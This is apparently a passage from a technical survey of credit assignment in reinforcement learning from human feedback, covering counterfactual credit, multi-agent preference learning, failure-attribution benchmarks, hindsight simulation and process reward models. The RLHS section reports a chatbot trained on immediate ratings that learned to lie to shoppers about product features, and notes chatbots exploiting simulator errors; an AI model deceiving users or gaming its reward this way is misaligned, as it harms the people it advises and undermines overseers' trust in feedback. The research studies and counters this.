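The first term is the value of the joint action to the team. The sum is the *counterfactual baseline*, which averages the team's value over every action a′ᵢ that agent i could have taken, weighted by how likely the agent was to take it, with the other agents' current actions held fixed. The difference is the ordinary advantage for agent i, given what the other agents did.

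If each robot at the doorway goes half the time, the credits are as follows.

| What happened | Reward | Credit to the first robot | Credit to the second robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| First goes, second waits | 10 | +5 | +7.5 |
| Both go | −5 | −7.5 | −7.5 |
| Both wait | 0 | −5 | −5 |

In the top row, the first robot goes and the second waits, which earns a reward of 10. If the first had waited, the reward would have been 0, so the average over its two options is 5 and its credit is 10 − 5 = 5. If the second had gone, the robots would have collided for a reward of −5, so its average is 2.5 and its credit is 10 − 2.5 = 7.5. The second robot gets more credit because its alternative was worse. The credits don't add up to the reward because they aren't shares of it. After a collision, each robot takes the full blame because either could have prevented it.

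To supply this credit directly, a human rater would have to imagine one agent acting differently while the other agents' current actions stayed the same, and then work out how the team would have carried on. The rater would have to repeat this for every action the agent might have taken and weight the results by the agent's action probabilities, which nobody can see. For a team of four with five actions each, that means 16 imagined continuations for a single moment, and the teammates would react to the change in each one.

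People may instead answer the easier question of whether the team would have managed without this agent. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) show in *The Trace Is the State* that the answer measures the value of the agent's presence, whatever it did on this occasion. For example, a proofreader whom the team badly needs can still have made a terrible correction today.

Chen, Sun and colleagues study teams of language models, where a developer can test what would have happened if an agent had sent a different message. If the agents communicate only through a written record, the developer can restore the record up to a certain message, replace that message, and let the rest of the team finish the job. Their method, C3, does this several times for each of several alternative messages. A message's credit is its average final reward minus the average for the other alternatives.

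One test of C3 used a team in which one model plans the solution to a mathematics problem and another carries it out. With four continuations per alternative message, C3's ranking of the messages had a correlation of 0.69 with a ranking based on 16 continuations. Two separate rankings based on 16 continuations had a correlation of only 0.73 with each other, so C3 had little room to improve on this measure. A network that learned to predict the values from the same runs reached a correlation of only 0.29.

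This works only if the record contains everything that affects what happens next, or if the missing parts are random and the developer can draw them again. A robot's surroundings and a live user's mood meet neither condition. Larger teams also leave fewer continuations for each message when the total is fixed. Eight continuations per task, spread over five messages, give each message fewer than two alternatives, which is too few to compare. The approach is rare so far. Of the 84 works that Zhang (2026) selected for *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, only C3 explicitly estimated counterfactual credit for single messages, though the selection was not meant to be complete. Other researchers use a language model to compare the agents' contributions.

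### What the rater and the agent can see

An agent in a team often sees only part of the situation, and the rater may see a different part. *Preference-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses a simulated game called Reference, in which two agents must each reach a landmark that only the other one knows at first. A rater who can see both agents' landmarks may think an agent is wandering pointlessly when it is waiting to learn where to go.

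A rater who sees more than the robot can distort the reward model. In the doorway example, suppose the rater watches through a ceiling camera and can always tell whether the partner is about to go, while the robot sees only the door. The partner is about to go in half the cases, so the rater says "wait" in those and "go" in the rest. All these labels are correct, but a reward model that receives only the robot's view has the same input in every case, so it learns that the two actions are equally good.

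With p at 0.5, waiting is worth 5 points and going is worth 2.5, because going at the wrong moment scores 15 points less than waiting would have, while waiting at the wrong moment scores only 10 less than going. Raters are almost unanimous in both cases, so the difference doesn't show in their choices, and even a reward model with the camera's view would struggle to learn it.

The robot may also know more than the rater. If it can see that its partner has stopped to pick something up, going is sensible, but a rater who can't see this and knows that the partner usually goes will call it reckless. Showing raters exactly what the agent saw would make their judgments fairer. It would also take away information that might help them predict the outcome, so developers have to decide whether raters should judge the decision or its result.

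### Which games people need to compare

Since the right action depends on what the others do, theorists look for a set of policies that suit each other. In a *Nash equilibrium*, no player can gain by changing its own policy while the others keep theirs. The *Nash gap* measures how far a set of policies π is from that:

Nash gap = Σ [best value player i could get by changing alone − Vᵢ(π)]

The gap adds up how much each player could gain by changing only its own strategy. If one robot always goes through the doorway and the other always waits, the gap is 0. If both always go, each could gain 15 points by waiting, so the gap is 30. An equilibrium, where the gap is 0, isn't always a good result for the team. If both robots go 40% of the time, the gap is also 0, but they earn only 4 points each.

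Zhang, Wang and colleagues asked what a fixed set of preference data must contain for a developer to find an equilibrium from it. The data are pairs of recorded games, with a separate preference for each player because what is good for one may be bad for another. Earlier work had shown that with a single agent, it is enough for the data to cover the best policy well, because a cautious learner can then stick to behaviour that the data show to be good.

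That isn't enough with several players. The proof uses two games in which each player chooses left or right. The first player wants a high score and the second wants a low one.

| First player, second player | Score in game 1 | Score in game 2 | In the data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left, left | 0.5 | 0.5 | Yes |
| Left, right | 1 | 0 | No |
| Right, left | 0 | 1 | No |
| Right, right | 0.5 | 0.5 | Yes |

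In game 1, left is always better for both players, so the equilibrium is left-left. In game 2, it is right-right. The data include both outcomes, so they cover the equilibrium of either game. But every recorded round scored 0.5, so in both games each preference is equally likely to go either way, and no one can tell the games apart however much of this data they collect.

A learner therefore has to choose policies without knowing which game it is playing. In game 1 a player gives up 0.5 whenever it goes right, and in game 2 it gives up 0.5 whenever it goes left. The Nash gaps in the two games add up to 1 for any choice of policies, so the gap is at least 0.5 in one of the games.

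The data lack *unilateral deviations*, cases in which one player departs from the equilibrium and the others don't. Here, if scores were visible, seeing left-right or right-left once would reveal the answer. Enough comparisons of either with left-left would also reveal it. Zhang, Wang and colleagues prove that data covering the equilibrium and every one-player deviation from it are sufficient.

Their algorithm finds all the reward functions that fit the preferences reasonably well. For each set of policies, it then calculates the lowest plausible value each player gets and the highest plausible value that player could get by changing alone. The differences between these two values, summed over the players, give a pessimistic estimate of the Nash gap, and the algorithm picks the policies with the smallest estimate. At the true equilibrium, the estimate depends only on the equilibrium and on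 one-player deviations from it. The data cover all of these, so the estimate is close to the true gap of 0. The chosen policies have an estimate at least as small, and their true gap can't be larger than their estimate, so it is also close to 0.

Covering an equilibrium and its one-player deviations is a much weaker requirement than covering everything. With three players, five actions each and only one move, there are 125 joint actions, but the requirement includes only 13 of them. In a longer game a deviation is a whole policy, so there are many more deviations. Collecting human feedback on them is also circular, because a developer must already have some idea of what the equilibrium is to record deviations from it.

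The algorithm in the proof is too slow to use, so the experiments used a simpler one. It trains a reward model on the preferences, then trains the agents on the reward model's scores, with a penalty for departing from the recorded play. The researchers varied the recorded play by mixing games between experts, games in which one weaker player joined a team of experts, games between weaker players, and games with random moves.

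| Recorded play | Spread | Reference | Overcooked |
|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter of each kind | −21.16 | −18.89 | 238.89 |
| Half expert, a quarter with one weaker player, a quarter random | −21.03 | −18.80 | 221.80 |
| Three quarters expert, a quarter random | −20.98 | −18.80 | 35.26 |
| All expert | −21.01 | −28.97 | 3.36 |

In Spread, agents have to cover a set of landmarks without colliding, and in Overcooked two agents work together in a kitchen. Learning only from expert games did badly in Reference and Overcooked. This fits the theory, but a simpler explanation is that expert games are all roughly equally good, so comparing them reveals little about what makes a game good. The same would be true with one agent.

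Comparing the middle two rows is a better test, because only the first includes games with one weaker player. Those games made a large difference in Overcooked and none in Spread or Reference. Even in Overcooked, scores without them varied widely between training runs. Results in Overcooked were similar with a second learning algorithm, but a third scored 0 with or without those games. In a fourth environment, a chasing game called Tag, the quality of the recorded play mattered more than its variety.

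In the experiments, a program rather than people generated the preferences by applying the Bradley-Terry formula to the games' true scores. The agents also maximised a combined team score, and the prey in Tag was a fixed, pretrained agent, so the experiments never tested the kind of contest that the proof relies on. Much of the success came from a penalty that kept the agents close to the recorded play. Without it, the agents in Overcooked scored 0 even with the most varied data.

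The experiments revealed a practical problem with team play. Expert partners often have fixed habits, such as a particular opening move or signal, and a reward model can learn to reward these habits whether or not they help. It can also assign a whole game's reward to one moment, because only the total affects the predicted preference. Zhang, Wang and colleagues added a penalty for sudden jumps in the predicted reward from one step to the next. The penalty improved results in Spread and Reference but not in Tag or Overcooked.

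Both theorems assume that the preferences are honest, if noisy. Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2026), in *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback*, allow an attacker to alter a fraction ε of the data in any way. If the data cover every policy of interest, the proven limit on the error this adds to the Nash gap grows roughly in proportion to ε. If they cover only an equilibrium and its one-player deviations, the limit grows with √ε, so making it ten times smaller would require removing 99% of the corrupted data, compared with about 90% in the first case. Both limits also increase with the number of agents.

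These algorithms, too, take an impractical amount of computation. Nika, Mandal and colleagues therefore offer a faster one that looks for a *coarse correlated equilibrium*, in which each player gets an instruction from a shared signal and no player can gain by deciding in advance to ignore it. If a traffic light at the doorway picked one robot at random to go, each robot would earn 10 points every time. A robot that ignored the light would average 2.5 points by always going and 5 by always waiting. The faster algorithm has the same √ε limit.

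### Finding who caused a failure

The closest thing to a test of how well people assign credit within a team is work on assigning blame when teams of language-model agents fail. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Who&When, a collection of 184 failed runs by 127 such teams. An algorithm assembled 126 of the teams, each for one question, and their runs last at most ten steps. The other 58 runs come from Magentic-One, a hand-designed team of five agents, and last up to 130 steps.

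For each run, annotators had to name the agent responsible for the failure and the step at which it made the *decisive error*. A mistake is decisive if correcting it and everything after it would turn the failure into a success. If several mistakes qualify, the earliest counts. Like the regret model, this definition assumes that everyone acts well afterwards. Taken literally, it means the first mistake would always be the decisive one, however trivial, because all later mistakes would be corrected too. In practice, the annotators also had to judge which mistakes were serious.

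Three experts in AI agents spent 30.9, 30.2 and 23.2 hours labeling the runs, or about 27 minutes per run. Sometimes they couldn't tell whether an agent had missed the answer or the answer wasn't there until they visited the websites it had used. They were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels and settled those by discussion. These specialists had the full log and no time limit, and the agents took turns and wrote in plain English. A rater watching several robots move at once would have none of these advantages.

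Zhang, Yin and colleagues then gave the job to GPT-4o. It was better at finding the right agent when it read the whole log at once, and did so 53.5% of the time. It was better at finding the right step when it went through the log one step at a time, but succeeded only 14.2% of the time. Random guessing would find the agent about 21% of the time and the step about 12% of the time, so the step-by-step method barely beat chance at finding the step.

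Newer models do much better. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested several on part of the same collection.

| Judge | Agent, short runs | Step, short runs | Agent, Magentic-One | Step, Magentic-One |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 29.1% | 19.1% | 12.0% | 4.2% |
| GPT-4o, whole log at once | 52.7% | 13.0% | 54.3% | 4.4% |
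| GPT-4o, step by step | 30.6% | 20.4% | 33.6% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 65.1% | 52.4% | 67.9% | 35.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 61.9% | 46.0% | 78.6% | 39.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.7% | 50.8% | 82.1% | 35.7% |

The 2026 percentages are consistent with test sets of 63 short runs and 28 Magentic-One runs, so Opus 4.8's lead over Opus 5 in the last column would be a single run. The improvement since GPT-4o is far too large to be due to chance, but the best models still miss the step in about half of the short runs and three fifths of the Magentic-One runs.

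Results also depend on the model and the instructions. In *DeFA* (2026), three models that went through all 184 logs step by step found the right agent 41% to 47% of the time and the exact step 22% to 27% of the time. They came within three steps about 60% of the time, which may be enough to help a person debug the system. That accuracy is less useful for training, because the blame would often fall on a nearby action, possibly by a different agent.

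Some of the models' apparent errors may come from the labels used to score them. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which three experts independently marked every step of 289 failed runs. In up to about 60% of cases, they disagreed about which step had caused the failure. One expert might expect an agent to search the web first, for example, while another thinks it reasonable to start by writing code. The paper concludes that there is often no single right answer, and that benchmarks allowing only one make models look worse than they are. However, the study deliberately gave the experts no guidance on what counted as a correct strategy, so a rubric might remove some of this disagreement.

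*TRAJDEBUG* (2026) reports more agreement. Three annotators reviewed each of 486 failed runs, and at least two of them agreed on 98.2% of the shorter runs, which averaged about 29 steps, and 91.9% of the longer ones, which averaged about 120. Agreement between two of three annotators is easier to reach than unanimity, so both findings can be true. The runs also came from customer-service and programming tasks, which usually involve less division of labour than a team like Magentic-One does.

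Annotators and model judges may also lack information that the agents had. Logs like those in Who&When contain what each agent wrote. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) explains that TraceElephant, the benchmark introduced in *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), also contains the input each agent received at every step. According to Zheng, Wu and colleagues, these complete records can make judges substantially more accurate.

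A newer collection, Who&When Pro, doesn't ask people to find the mistake. Its creators inserted an error into successful runs and kept only the runs that then failed. This applies the definition of a decisive error in reverse. *ReCast* (2026) reports 12,326 runs, with the responsible agent and step known in advance. *DeFA* notes that some of the runs still have more than one acceptable answer. Inserted errors may also be easier to spot than natural ones.

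*CoEvo-RSI* (2026) tests judges only on 1,750 runs by teams. It leaves out the collection's single-agent runs as "nearly saturated" because judges already do very well on them. This suggests much of the remaining difficulty comes from having several agents, although team runs may also be harder for other reasons, such as their length.

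## Deriving feedback on actions from outcomes, continuations and model judges

If a developer can return to an earlier point in a run and try a different action, as C3 does with messages, raters don't have to imagine the result. They only have to judge how the two versions ended. Other methods show raters what an action led to before asking for a rating, or use a model to estimate how much each step contributed. These methods avoid asking people to rate an action without knowing its effects, but they require a resettable environment, a believable simulation or a reliable model. In most of the experiments so far, a model has also done the judging instead of a person.

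### Two conversations with the same beginning

*Regressing the Relative Future* (Gao, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea of going back to an earlier point so that it works for conversations. In its method, REFUEL, a chatbot talks with a user up to a randomly chosen turn, then gives two different replies at that turn. Both conversations continue to their end, and a reward model gives each full conversation a single score.

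Call the conversation so far s, the two replies y and y′, and the final scores R and R′. No points come before the end, so the action value Q(s, y) is the average of R over all the ways the conversation could continue after y. The same is true of y′ and R′. Subtracting one from the other gives

E[R − R′] = Q(s, y) − Q(s, y′) = A(s, y) − A(s, y′)

The state value V(s) cancels because both replies start from the same conversation, so the difference in final scores is an unbiased estimate of how much better one reply is than the other. A single difference may be far off, but the errors average to zero.

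For example, suppose a user asks a chatbot how to remove a stain without naming the fabric. The chatbot can ask about the fabric or guess. If it asks, the final score is 7 three-quarters of the time and 3 otherwise, because some users lose patience, so the average is 6. If it guesses, the score is 8 or 2 with equal probability, so the average is 5. Asking is better by 1 point on average, but comparing one conversation where the chatbot asks with one where it guesses can't show this. The difference between the two scores is −1, 5, −5 or 1, and guessing scores higher half the time. The mean difference over 100 such pairs would usually be within half a point of the true average.

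REFUEL uses these differences to train the policy directly. With the usual penalty for drifting, here measured from the policy's previous version, the best new policy multiplies each reply's old probability by e^(ηQ) and rescales the results to add up to 1. A larger η means a weaker penalty. Comparing two replies removes the rescaling factor and leaves

(1/η) · [ln(π_new(y | s) / π_old(y | s)) − ln(π_new(y′ | s) / π_old(y′ | s))] = Q(s, y) − Q(s, y′)

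Training minimizes the squared error between the left side and the observed R − R′. The best fit to noisy numbers under squared error is their average, so REFUEL can take one pair per conversation and let the network average over many similar conversations. It doesn't need a second network to estimate values.

Developers can also train models on preferences between whole conversations. Gao and colleagues cite 2024 work by Shani and colleagues that extends preference learning to dialogues with several turns, without assuming that each conversation has a score. These comparisons account for the later effects of each reply, but they don't show which reply made the difference. If two conversations share only the user's opening question, the difference in their final scores is an unbiased estimate of how much better one first reply is than the other. By the third turn, the conversations have already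 diverged, so the difference in scores also reflects the earlier turns. REFUEL avoids this problem by choosing the turn at which the conversations diverge.

### How much it helped

In the main experiment, Gao and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B, a small open model from Meta, while the much larger Llama-3.1-70B played the user. GPT-4 then compared each trained chatbot's conversations with those of the original Llama-3-8B on 500 test prompts. The table gives the percentage of comparisons each chatbot won.

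| Chatbot | Turn 1 | Turn 3 | Turn 4 | Turn 5 | Average of all five turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| REFUEL | 55.2 | 58.8 | 57.2 | 58.6 | 56.6 |
| Trained only on the last reply of its own conversations | 55.2 | 54.2 | 52.4 | 57.8 | 54.2 |
| Trained by branching from recorded conversations | 58.3 | 53.8 | 51.0 | 54.6 | 54.2 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, without further training | 70.4 | 61.0 | 53.0 | 55.4 | 61.2 |

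REFUEL had the highest average win rate of the trained chatbots, and it did better in later turns than in the first. The 70B model won more often overall, though Gao and colleagues emphasise that REFUEL beat it in turns 4 and 5. Each win rate is based on 500 conversations and has a sampling error of about two points, so leads of three or four points are weak evidence.

The clearest evidence that it matters where the branches start comes from a second experiment, in which the user's questions came from existing datasets and didn't change with the chatbot's replies. On one of the two datasets, REFUEL beat the starting model 79.6% of the time. A similar method that branched from recorded conversations instead of the chatbot's own beat it only 34.4% of the time. That training had made the chatbot worse, because it had practised continuing conversations that it would never have had. On the other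 dataset the two methods were much closer, at 82.8% and 78.6%.

No person judged anything during this training. A person could replace the reward model and compare the two endings, but they would give a choice instead of a score difference, and averaging choices gives a different answer. In the stain example, if raters follow the Bradley-Terry model, about 57% of their votes would go to the conversation that began by asking, since large and small differences both count as one vote. A developer who fitted scores to those votes would estimate a difference of about 0.26 instead of 1. If one reply usually ends slightly better but occasionally ends disastrously, the votes can favour it even when its average score is lower. Raters would also have to read two whole conversations for each vote on a single turn.

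### What has to be restored

It is easy to restore the text of a conversation but hard to restore a live user's state of mind. Gao and colleagues avoided this problem because a model played the user or the questions were fixed in advance.

Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, surveys 69 papers on credit assignment for language models and sets out when a comparison of this kind is valid. As with C3, the developer has to restore everything that affects what happens next, then run both branches with the same policy, time limit and scoring. A written log may not be enough. For example, an agent might be shown two versions of a web page equally often. It sees a screenshot, clicks the top button on one version and the bottom button on the other, and always succeeds. The log records the clicks but not the screenshots. This log is consistent with the top button working on both versions and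 the bottom button on only one, which would make the top button better by half a success on average. It is equally consistent with the reverse. Collecting more logs of the same kind won't show which button is better, but restoring the page and trying both buttons would.

Even with a faithful reset, running the continuations can take a lot of computation. Averaging 100 pairs of continuations for one click halfway through a 318-step computer task would take nearly 32,000 further steps. REFUEL reduces the number of continuations per action by sharing information between similar situations, but each one still has to run to the end.

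### Showing the rater what happened next

A rater can also judge a single run after seeing its consequences. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) proposes this for chatbots that advise people, where the value of a reply depends on what the person does with it. Rating such a reply immediately has the same weakness as rating a single action. For example, a shopper may be delighted with a television recommendation but disappointed when the television arrives.

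Liang and colleagues distinguish two values. Let U(s) be the benefit a user can expect if the world is really in state s, given what the user will do next. Then

foresight value = Σ b(s) · U(s)

hindsight value = Σ p(s) · U(s)

Here b(s) is the probability that the rater gives to state s after talking to the chatbot, and p(s) is the probability from a separate world model. The chatbot's words can change b(s) but not p(s), as long as the developer keeps the conversation out of the world model's input.

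Suppose a shopper needs a television with 8K resolution, but none of the available models has it. A suitable purchase is worth 1, an unsuitable one −1, and buying nothing 0. If the chatbot falsely claims that one model is 8K, the shopper may be 90% sure that it is and expect a value of 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 from buying it. If the chatbot is honest, the shopper buys nothing and gets 0. Under the Bradley-Terry model, 69 in 100 raters who judge by the shopper's expected value prefer the lie. Raters who know what arrived compare −1 with 0, and 27 in 100 of them prefer the lie.

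RLHS ("reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation") simulates the outcome so that no real customer has to make a bad purchase. In its shopping task, the chatbot could see a table with the prices and eight features of three products, with some entries marked as unspecified. A simulated customer, played by Llama-3.1-70B, asked questions and then bought one product or none. With immediate feedback, the customer compared two chatbots' service right after this decision. With hindsight feedback, the customer first learned more about the outcome, such as whether the product met the requirement. Liang and colleagues collected 11,000 such preferences for each task, and also tested restaurant recommendations and course advice.

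As training with immediate feedback continued, the simulated customers gave higher ratings, but the true value of their purchases fell below zero. One chatbot claimed that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did. With hindsight feedback, both ratings and value rose.

Liang and colleagues then tested two of the trained chatbots with 200 people, 100 for each, across ten shopping scenarios. Participants received a requirement, questioned the chatbot, decided whether to buy and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement. Everyone then rated the service again, and buyers chose whether to keep the product.

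| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True value of the decision (at most 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Rate of regret | 64% | 23% |

The first row matters most for RLHF because it shows that real people initially rated the misleading chatbot as highly as the honest one. Their initial ratings of the misleading chatbot did not correlate significantly with how well they had chosen. The study is less direct evidence about training on human hindsight, because a model supplied the training preferences and people only tested the results. The participants were also shopping to meet assigned requirements and had nothing of their own at stake.

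The approach extends naturally to single actions, because a rater can watch what follows in simulation instead of estimating the final term of the bootstrapped return. But the simulation has to predict outcomes well. For a television recommendation, it only has to look up the resolution in a table, whereas for a robot it has to predict how a glass will slide. A chatbot can also exploit errors in the simulation, although Liang and colleagues argue that these do little harm because the chatbot can't influence them. For example, if the simulation wrongly treats unspecified resolutions as 8K, the chatbot can raise its score by recommending televisions with no listed resolution.

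Hindsight can also lead raters to score a sensible gamble poorly because it happened to lose. Showing them several simulated outcomes would help, but it would take more of their time.

### Dividing the outcome among the steps

Where neither resets nor simulations are practical, developers can train a model to estimate how each step changed the chances of success. Some algorithms give every token of a reply the same credit, but doing this with every step of a long run is even cruder. Zhang mentions programming agents that averaged about 64 turns per task. If one of them failed, this method would penalize a disastrous command on turn 3 and dozens of sensible later commands equally.

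AgentPRM, a 2025 method described in Zhang's survey, trains a critic to predict success from each point in a run. After every step, it moves its earlier prediction slightly towards the later one:

V(s_t) ← V(s_t) + α · δ_t, where δ_t = r_t + γ · V(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t)

The quantity δ_t is the change in the predicted outcome at that step, plus any reward received. The credit for a step combines its own change with those that follow:

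credit = δ_t + γλ · δ_{t+1} + (γλ)² · δ_{t+2} + …

The setting λ determines how much weight later changes get. For example, with γ at 1, an agent booking a train ticket has a predicted chance of success of 0.5 at the start, 0.8 after a good search and 0.3 after it picks the wrong date. It then pays, and the task fails.

| Step | Credit with λ = 0 | Credit with λ = 0.5 | Credit with λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
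| Searches for trains | +0.30 | −0.03 | −0.50 |
| Picks the wrong date | −0.50 | −0.65 | −0.80 |
| Pays | −0.30 | −0.30 | −0.30 |

With λ at 0, the search gets credit for improving the agent's chances, but that credit is only as accurate as the critic's predictions. With λ at 1, the credit depends more on the actual outcome, so the search gets part of the penalty for the wrong date. Raising λ from 0 to 1 reduces the first problem but worsens the second. The critic also learns from the run, and with α at 0.1, its prediction just before payment falls from 0.3 to 0.27.

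AgentPRM's main advantage over sampling continuations is that it never has to rerun the environment from the middle of a run. According to Zhang, its developers report that it used samples eight times as efficiently. It only needs a judgment of whether the run succeeded. A program usually makes that judgment, but if a person did, developers could turn human verdicts on whole runs into credit for single steps.

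SWEET-RL, from researchers at Meta, gives the critic information that the agent doesn't have. During training, the critic has access to the correct answer and the rest of the run, so it can identify an early question to the user as the right one to ask. Its scores for each turn determine which responses the agent learns to prefer. The agent still gets only the information it will have in use. This makes intermediate steps easier to check, but somebody must supply the correct answers. As in the earlier ceiling camera example, the critic may also penalise the agent for failing to use information it didn't have. Zhang notes that most credit-assignment methods don't separate bad decisions from missing information, or from sensible attempts to find things out.

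HCAPO, a 2026 method, uses a language model to read a finished run and generate alternatives for each turn. It needs neither a reset nor a trained critic, but it brings back the problem of relying on imagined continuations, which now come from a model. A run's success doesn't show whether a particular step helped or the agent was lucky. Zhang treats scores from critics and model judges as proxies until someone checks them against real continuations from a restored state.

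### Models that rank situations

A language model can also judge situations instead of actions. Lin (2025), in *Enhancing Reinforcement Learning with Error-Prone Language Models*, samples pairs of consecutive states from an environment and asks a model which is closer to the goal. In one task, an agent has to find a key, unlock a door and reach a green square. A scoring network learns from the answers with the Bradley-Terry formula, just as a reward model learns from human preferences. The reward for a step is then the change in score:

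reward = score(new state) − score(old state)

This prevents the circling described earlier. If the corridor scores 3 and the doorway scores 4, stepping into the doorway and back earns 1 − 1 = 0. Without discounting, the changes over a whole run add up to the last state's score minus the first's, so the total depends only on where the agent ends up. Lin adds a small penalty for each step, usually a constant, because otherwise wandering would not lower the total.

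Taking differences also reduces the harm from inconsistent judgments. If the model ranks the doorway first in eight answers out of ten, the fitted difference is ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.4. If it ranks the doorway first in only five, the difference is 0, and the agent receives no reward for the step instead of a misleading one.

Lin checked the rankings against the correct order in three grid worlds. GPT-4 was right 98% to 100% of the time, and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model 89% to 93%. Two weaker models were right 54% to 76% of the time, and agents trained on their single answers failed in the two worlds with locked doors. Asking a weak judge the same question several times can help. In a test with artificial errors, an agent trained on rankings that were only 60% accurate became nearly optimal when Lin used ten rankings for each pair. But those errors were random and independent, while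 a real model may repeat the same mistake all ten times, which would make a wrong answer look certain.

For teams, Lin has the model rank each pair of states from one agent's point of view at a time, so that a useful agent and an idle one don't get the same credit. Lin also has the model assume that the teammate will do what is best for the team, which is meant to stop agents from waiting for each other or doing a lazy partner's work. This assumption gives the model a fixed partner to reason about, but the agent's real partner may act differently. It also doesn't settle cases like the doorway, where the partner's best action depends on what the first robot does.

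In a task where two agents must press two switches to open a door, agents trained on rewards from GPT-4o's rankings reached the best possible result within 250,000 steps, while agents trained on a shared team reward learned more slowly. Single rankings from a model with 8 billion parameters produced no useful policy in this task, although the same model succeeded in two other team tasks. The condition labelled "human" in Lin's results used a hand-coded rule instead of human raters.

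People could have ranked the pairs instead of the model. The two-switch task needed 4,400 ranked pairs, and the largest grid world needed 6,000. At four seconds per pair, one person would finish the first in about five hours and the second in about seven. Developers could therefore use this method with human feedback, or at least have people check a good part of the model's rankings.

### Models that compare teammates

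A model can also judge which of two agents is contributing more. *MARS-RA* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives a model that can read images the camera views of two robots, and the model chooses one or declares a tie. It sees each pair in both orders, in case it favours whichever comes first. The Bradley-Terry formula combines the answers into a contribution score for each robot, and a further step turns these scores into shares that add up to 1. Each robot's extra reward is the discounted change in its share, added to the team's reward for finishing the task.

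Wang and colleagues tested this with simulated robots that left when their batteries ran out and later returned. Comparisons suit such teams because they work for any two robots present. Two robots had to pass through a gate without colliding, three had to herd sheep, and four had to collect balls. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge, the robots succeeded in 52%, 68% and 46% of attempts. Robots trained with the same learning algorithm but only the final reward succeeded in 2%, 6% and 3%. Numerical scores from the judge gave worse and less stable results than comparisons on these tasks, but worked about as well in the kitchen game Overcooked.

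Comparing how much two robots contributed doesn't show whether either one chose well. If the judge prefers the yellow robot to the blue one in 12 of 16 comparisons, their shares are 0.75 and 0.25. If their shares later become equal, yellow loses about 0.25 and blue gains as much, even if yellow has just made the right decision to wait. The two robots can never gain at the same time. After a collision that either could have prevented, counterfactual credit penalizes both robots, but a comparison can at worst rate them equal, so any penalty on both has to come from the task itself.

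Training took up to 30 hours, compared with 16 without the judge. It ran for 50 million simulated steps, with a decision every 32 steps, or about 1.6 million decisions. If the judge compared two robots in both orders at each decision, it made more than 3 million comparisons. A person taking four seconds for each would need about 3,500 hours, so human raters could check a sample but couldn't replace the judge.

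Wang and colleagues also trained a policy in a 3D scan of a real room and transferred it to two physical robots, which passed through the doorway safely in 16 of 25 attempts. The judge for that policy was a much smaller model, Qwen3-VL 8B, which made 16 comparisons per decision and was used only during training.

The best judges in the simulated tasks agreed about 70% of the time with the reward function that the researchers had written for each task, and most mistakes came when every robot was facing a wall. Neither this figure nor the researchers' proof that repeated comparisons filter out errors shows that the judges agree with people. The proof shows that the scores converge to the judge's own underlying preferences, so if a judge always favours the robot in front, more comparisons will only measure that bias more precisely. Before developers can call such rankings human feedback, they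 need to have people compare the same robots and see how often the model agrees.

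## Where feedback on single steps works, and the case for preferring it

A rater usually can't tell what a single action is worth, so developers estimate it from outcomes, simulations and model judges. Step-level feedback has its best record in mathematics, where a rater often can judge a single step, because a line of algebra either follows from the lines above it or doesn't, whatever comes later. Some researchers favour step-level feedback elsewhere too, because it may need fewer comparisons and because it gives an agent less reason to game its reward over several steps.

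### Marking a solution line by line

The best-known experiment is reported in OpenAI's *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023). A model based on GPT-4 solved problems from MATH, a collection of hard mathematics questions, writing one step per line, and people marked the steps as positive, negative or neutral. In one problem, the denominator of a fraction is 7 less than 3 times the numerator, the fraction equals 2/5, and the task is to find the numerator. The solution calls the numerator x and writes x/(3x − 7) = 2/5, then 5x = 2(3x − 7), then 5x = 6x − 14. To check the last of these lines, a labeller only has to multiply out the bracket in the line before.

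The labellers knew the correct final answer but had no worked solution. Before the main round they marked 30 test questions, and the researchers kept only labellers whose marks matched the researchers' own at least 75% of the time. Labellers stopped at the first negative step. Judging a whole solution without an answer key also means looking for a first mistake, so stopping there kept the work similar. The training set had about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems.

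Lightman and colleagues used the labels to train a *process reward model*, which estimates the probability that each step is correct and multiplies these probabilities to score the solution. Ten steps at 98% each give a score of 0.82. If one of them drops to 30%, the score falls to 0.25. For comparison, they trained an *outcome reward model* only on whether final answers were right. They then used each model to pick the best of many solutions to the same problem.

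The process model picked a correct solution for 78.2% of 500 MATH problems kept out of training. On 234 questions from newer mathematics, physics and chemistry exams, with 100 solutions to choose from, it was right 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for the outcome model and 61.3% for taking the most common answer. The process model's lead over the outcome model ranged from 4 percentage points on competition mathematics to 18 on calculus.

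The two models had been trained on different solutions, so Lightman and colleagues ran a more controlled test on a smaller scale. They trained small reward models on identical solutions, and step labels worked better than outcome labels at every amount of data. But the step labels in that test came from the large process model, not from people. The researchers also didn't use either kind of reward model to train the model that wrote the solutions. Their results show that step labels make reward models better at evaluating finished solutions, but not that a policy learns more from step labels. They also cite a 2022 study of grade-school problems in which the two kinds of feedback led to similar results, and suggest that it used too few step labels to show a difference.

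### Why the steps were easy to judge

Lightman and colleagues think step labels worked well because they make credit assignment easier. They had chosen convincing wrong solutions for people to mark, so only about 14% of the solutions reached the right answer, but labellers marked about 73% of the steps as correct. With step labels, the reward model can learn where a solution went wrong and that the earlier steps were fine, rather than only that there was a mistake somewhere.

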